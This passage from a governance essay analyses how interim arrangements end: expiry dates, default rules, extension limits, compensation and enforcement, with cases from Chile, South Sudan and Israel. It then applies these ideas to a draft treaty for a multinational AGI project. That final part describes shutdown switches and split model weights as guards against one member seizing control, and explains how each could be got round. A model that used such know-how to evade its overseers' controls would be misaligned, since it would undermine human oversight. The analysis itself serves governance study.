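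For a provisional order, an end date mainly counters increasing returns and vested interests. People who believe in the date will build less on the interim rules and pay less for the privileges those rules create. Gersen's way of valuing laws shows how this works. Suppose a law brings somebody a benefit of *v* each year, and each year's benefit counts for only *δ* times as much as the one before. A permanent law is then worth *v* / (1 − *δ*). If the law instead lasts *n* years at a time, with a chance *p* of renewal whenever it expires, its value becomes

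*v* × (1 − *δ*<sup>*n*</sup>) / [(1 − *δ*) × (1 − *p* × *δ*<sup>*n*</sup>)]

With a benefit of 1 a year, a *δ* of 0.95 and a term of five years, the results are:

| Expected chance of each renewal | Value of the law to its beneficiary |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 7.4 |
| 90% | 14.9 |
| 100% (in effect permanent) | 20.0 |

If everybody believes that a law will expire on schedule, the time limit removes more than three-quarters of the law's value to its beneficiary. If people see a 90 per cent chance of renewal, the limit removes only a quarter of that value, and they will lobby and invest almost as if the law were permanent. A deadline that is too short can therefore do harm, because each extension, like the four in Nepal, gives people a reason to doubt the next deadline.

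The expiry date also determines who will be in office when the arrangement ends. The Sedition Act of 1798, which American officials used to prosecute critics of the government, expired on 3 March 1801, the day before the next presidential term began. The party that passed it therefore never had to live under it with an opponent as president.

Fixed expiry dates work badly if nobody can predict the pace of events. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues for explicitly temporary commitments because AGI might make it possible to bind people indefinitely. He proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a fixed period, such as 20 years, or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation, unless they are reauthorised. He thinks this suits questions that people are not yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AI systems should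 have, who may use the resources of space, and how to govern a project to build AGI.

Suppose an AI project uses 1 unit of computation in its first year and doubles its use every year. It will have used 31 units after five years, so drafters who want a review at about that point could set the limit at 31. If its use grows tenfold each year instead, the project will reach the limit after 2.2 years, and the review will come sooner because the technology has moved faster.

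A computation limit also has weaknesses. Better methods let a developer get more from each unit of computation, so the review might come too late. The holder may also run the computers and report its own usage. It would be safer to set both a date and a computation limit, end the order at whichever is reached first, and have another party measure the computation used.

### What happens if there is no successor

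If the interim rules continue when the parties fail to agree on a replacement, a holder who likes them can wait. A default worse than the interim rules counters both status quo bias and control by beneficiaries, because nobody can keep the present arrangement by doing nothing. But a painful default hurts some parties more than others, which affects the terms each can get.

In the base example, the new settlement is worth 130 in total and the talks reduce each party's payoff by 4. Suppose the parties can divide the 130 as they like and split evenly whatever they gain by avoiding failure.

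| If the talks fail | Value of failure to A, B and C | Gain from agreeing | A receives | B and C each receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interim rules continue | 40, 30, 30 | 18 | 50 | 40 |
| A lapse that hurts B and C most | 30, 5, 5 | 78 | 60 | 35 |
| A lapse that hurts A most | 10, 15, 15 | 78 | 40 | 45 |

The two lapses are equally harsh in total, and either gives the parties far more reason to agree than the interim rules do. But A ends up with 60 under one and 40 under the other. A holder with loyal troops and its own oil revenue can probably survive a lapse better than an opposition that depends on the constitution for its safety, so a deadline meant to put pressure on that holder could strengthen it.

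A harsh reversion point may also fail to produce agreement. In 2011 the US Congress told a committee of 12 members to find at least $1.2 trillion of savings over ten years, and set automatic cuts to defence and domestic programmes to follow if it failed. Legislators expected both parties to hate the cuts, but the committee still failed to agree, and the cuts began in March 2013.

Parties can change the reversion point (the rules that apply if no new settlement is adopted) while talks are under way, as they did in Chile. *Elite non-cooperation in polarized democracies* (García-Huidobro, 2023) treats the agreement that Chilean parties reached in November 2019 as an interim constitution. Under it, the drafters started from a blank page, so the 1980 constitution would not fill the gap if they deadlocked over a clause, but it would stay in force if voters rejected the whole draft. As the drafters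 lost popularity, the right and centre-left agreed to make the old constitution easier to amend. García-Huidobro sees this as a way to reassure undecided voters who wanted change that they could reject the draft without giving up on reform.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison warned that if all laws expired together and nobody renewed them in time, property rights would disappear and "the most violent struggles" would follow. Drafters can avoid much of this by letting only some powers lapse. Courts, contracts and police powers could continue, while the holder loses the power to borrow, appoint senior officials or change electoral law. South Africa's fallback similarly kept the state running but required a fresh election if the constitution-making process failed.

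### Who drafts the successor

The simplest way for an interim holder to obstruct a permanent arrangement is never to produce a proposal. Giving the drafting to people outside the holder's control counters this. But drafters who represent only one side can write a text that the other side, or the voters, will not accept.

In Chile, the right agreed to the drafting of a new constitution partly because every clause would need the support of two-thirds of the drafters, which it expected to give it a veto. It then won only 37 of the 155 seats (Prieto and Verdugo, 2021, *How Political Narratives Affect the Self-Enforcing Nature of Interim Constitutions*), short of the 52 it needed to block a clause. *How not to write a constitution* (Larrain, Negretto and Voigt, 2023) gives three reasons why voters rejected the draft in 2022: the right's exceptionally small presence, control of the convention by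 independents without parties, and a highly decentralised and public writing process.

The draft that voters rejected in 2023 had the opposite bias. *The law and political economy of highly detailed constitutional regulations* argues that the drafters wrote unusually specific clauses to protect disputed free-market arrangements from ordinary politics.

A supermajority rule protects a party only if the party wins enough seats to use it. Drafters of an interim order could guarantee each main group enough seats to block a draft, whatever the election result. More groups could then veto a draft, which would make deadlock more likely. That makes it more important to name a substitute, such as a panel of experts, whose draft goes forward if the first body misses its deadline.

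### Who may extend the order, and how often

Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the temporary laws studied in Israel's parliament, the Knesset, had expired. Scholars have often assumed that legislatures routinely renew such laws. The Knesset let most of them expire even as their share of all laws rose from 3.49 per cent in the first Knesset to 15.41 per cent in the nineteenth. Few people have measured this anywhere else.

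The American record is mixed. Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, but in March 2006 it renewed most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law it had passed after the September 2001 attacks. Gersen also describes a movement that began in 1976 and led half the states to adopt periodic reviews, after which an agency would close unless legislators voted to keep it. The reviews took a lot of work and soon fell out of favour. One judge, Guido Calabresi, concluded that they had removed only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway.

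These cases suggest that the Israeli result may not apply to provisional orders. No official's job depended on the assault weapons ban, but legislators who extend a provisional order often extend their own terms. The overall rate at which temporary laws expire therefore probably overstates the chance that such an order will end.

Renewal can become routine even without a selfish motive. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked Jewish Israelis whether the security service should be allowed to use physical interrogation in terrorism cases. In the first of three experiments, with 1,206 people, some read that the policy was new and others that it was already in force. People were more willing to extend an existing policy than to approve a new one, although they learned nothing about whether it had worked. They were also more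 willing to accept the policy as a temporary measure when the researchers offered that as a compromise.

Together, these effects produce what the legal scholar Emily Berman calls the "sunset paradox," in which a time limit helps a measure pass, and the measure is then more likely to survive because it is already in force. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* reports a related pattern in the Knesset, where government bills with sunset clauses passed significantly more often than government bills in general. The bills may have differed in other ways too, and the experiments tested members of the public rather than legislators. Still, these findings give a reason to distrust anyone who defends a bad interim rule by pointing out that it will expire.

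Supporters of expiry dates reply that a renewal vote makes legislators look at a measure again. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time for this purpose, and Alexander Hamilton expected each vote to give the opposition a chance to warn the public. Kysar (2011) doubts that expiry dates usually bring lawmakers better information or more flexibility. In *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, Fagan and Faure (2011) find Kysar's argument compelling for tax law but too broad elsewhere. Motsenok and colleagues review case studies that support Kysar's doubts in the case of counterterrorism, where legislatures often extended powers without further debate.

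An extension rule could make routine renewal harder by allowing only one extension of a few months, requiring the consent of parties outside the government, and making supporters publish a list of unfinished tasks. South Sudan's 2024 extension showed that the consent of other parties protects the public only if those parties gain nothing from delay. The rule is useless if the holder can amend it by an ordinary vote.

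### What the holder receives for leaving

Compensating people who benefit from an interim arrangement directly addresses their interest in keeping it. The compensation could be a pension, a chance to compete for office, legal protection, or an asset such as the licences that Dublin gave its taxi operators. A promise of payment is more believable if a bank or foreign government that neither side controls already has the money and releases it only after the holder has left. AI systems might one day enforce such promises more reliably than people can.

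The payment should not grow with the holder's power to obstruct, because that would reward obstruction. It could even shrink with time, but the holder might then refuse to leave sooner than it would with a fixed payment. In the base example, the holder, A, gains 2 from a new settlement, and each year of use reduces the gain by 0.5. A fixed payment of 3 would keep A willing to leave until the tenth year but give it no reason to hurry. If the payment also fell by 0.5 a year, A would lose part of it by waiting, but would refuse to leave after the fifth year.

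Many people object to paying someone to give up power that was only lent to them. Generous terms may also attract people who want interim office for the payment. Setting the terms before anyone knows who the holder will be reduces both problems, since the parties can then treat the payment as part of the job.

Lesser officials can also affect whether an interim arrangement ends. A promise to keep an interim agency's staff and honour its contracts gives people who have come to depend on the interim rules less to fear when those rules are replaced. The promise won't work if the purpose of the new settlement is to get rid of that agency.

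### Who enforces the end

Courts can enforce an end date if other people obey them, as South Africa's ruling party did and Somalia's president may not.

Where no court is strong enough to enforce the interim rules, each party has to do better by keeping them than by breaking them. García-Huidobro explains Chile's agreement as insurance for both sides, with the two-thirds rule protecting the right and the blank page protecting the left. Within months, however, Congress had added rules for equal numbers of men and women, easier entry for independents, and reserved seats for Indigenous people. The right's negotiators had refused the gender rule and the reserved seats in the original talks. The additions made the convention more representative, but much of the right concluded that its insurance was gone and campaigned against a new constitution.

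Prieto and Verdugo, who wrote before voters rejected the first draft, think beliefs also help hold such an agreement together. On one account, Chile's process was meant to preserve continuity and bring gradual change, while on another it was meant to break with the past in the name of the people. Each account had a moderate and a radical version. They argue that the interim rules were more likely to bind the parties if the moderate versions prevailed, presumably because moderates on both sides could accept the same procedure for different reasons. The failure of Chile's process is consistent with this, though many Chileans blame the drafters' chaotic conduct instead.

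*After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can go on affecting behaviour after it lapses, including behaviour that never depended on official enforcement. If people keep obeying out of habit, that could preserve order during a short gap between constitutions. But it could also help a holder whose mandate has ended, if clerks and soldiers keep following the holder's orders. A clear public end date gives them a common moment to stop.

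### A draft treaty for the first AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft of a treaty modelled on Intelsat. Nine founding members would build AGI together: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Forethought presents the draft as a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The treaty is explicitly interim, but it only partly specifies how the arrangement would end.

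| Choice | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| End date | Definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner |
| If talks fail | Nothing |
| Who drafts the successor | Nothing |
| Extension | No separate rule, but two-thirds of the votes can amend the treaty |
| Compensation for leaving | Nothing specific, though members share the profits |
| Enforcement | The project enforces its own agreements by a two-thirds vote |

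The deadline depends on who decides that AGI exists. The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, and leaves doubtful cases to an expert committee. It doesn't specify who appoints the experts. Appointments are not on its list of major decisions, so a simple majority would be enough, and the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. If AGI arrived in 2030, a committee that refused to recognise it could move the deadline from 2035 to 2045. AI could also give the project great power long before it met the draft's definition of AGI.

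The voting rules may give the United States more control than Forethought intends. Votes follow ownership: 52 per cent for the United States, 15 per cent for the other founders together, 10 per cent for countries that obey the project's rules, and 23 per cent for later buyers. Companies can be among the later buyers but cannot vote. If the two-thirds needed to amend the treaty counts only shares that carry votes, and the last 23 per cent is unsold or held by companies, the United States would have 52 of at most 77 points, or at least 67.5 per cent. It could then amend the treaty alone and postpone the end date. Forethought's broader proposal would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

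If the talks failed, the interim arrangement would presumably continue, as Intelsat's would have. The United States needed Intelsat's other members, but a project with AGI might need much less from anyone. Closing the project on the deadline would be a poor remedy, because half its computers would be on American soil and the United States could probably restart alone. A better remedy would be to cut the American share of the votes automatically, perhaps to 40 per cent, until the members agreed on something else. The United States could keep 52 per cent of the profits as compensation for the lost votes.

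Forethought's proposal also includes physical safeguards against an American takeover, though again the draft treaty omits them. Every founding member's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work), and six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

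These safeguards would help most in the early stages. A switch can stop a known data centre, but not a copy of the model in a secret one. Splitting the weights protects a stored model, but the chips need usable weights to run it, so whoever controls the chips may find a way to copy the weights. A member with a large lead might also use what it had learned to train a new model outside the agreement. The other founders could refuse to supply that member with chip-making equipment, but this would work only until AI helped it make its own. After that, as Forethought accepts, the project would decide whether to give power back.

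Shared switches also create a risk that a founder will stop the project for a bad reason. If any founder could use one alone, and each had a 2 per cent chance a year of misusing it, this would happen about once every six years. Requiring several founders to agree would make mistakes rarer but slow the response to a real takeover.

### Does a deadline encourage a power grab?

Interim leaders who know when they must leave office also know how long they have to prevent it. This makes Madison's worry about factions more pressing, and President Kiir's conduct in the months before South Sudan's planned election fits this pattern.

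Holders of interim power have as much reason to entrench themselves without an end date as with one, and they have more time to do it. But a deadline can concentrate their efforts in a few dangerous months. Drafters can respond by restricting the holders' powers during the final year, especially over elections, courts and the security forces.

Another answer is to reduce what the holder would lose by leaving. Suppose a holder values staying in power at 40 and leaving at 10, and an attempt to stay lowers either value by 5. The attempt is worthwhile if it raises the chance of staying by more than about 17 percentage points. If compensation raises the value of leaving to 34, that threshold rises to about 83 points. This works only if the compensation protects the holder from what they fear, since a pension will not persuade someone who expects prison.

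The objection is hardest to answer for an AGI project. The holders' power could grow fastest in the five years after AGI, which would give them a reason to entrench themselves and new means of doing it. Settling everything before AGI arrives would avoid this, but it would lose the main advantage of an interim arrangement, which is that people may understand the questions better later. A compromise is to settle the procedure at the start and leave the substance for later. While the United States still depends on the others' chips, money and consent, the members could decide who will draft the definitive treaty, how many votes it needs and whose powers shrink if it is late.
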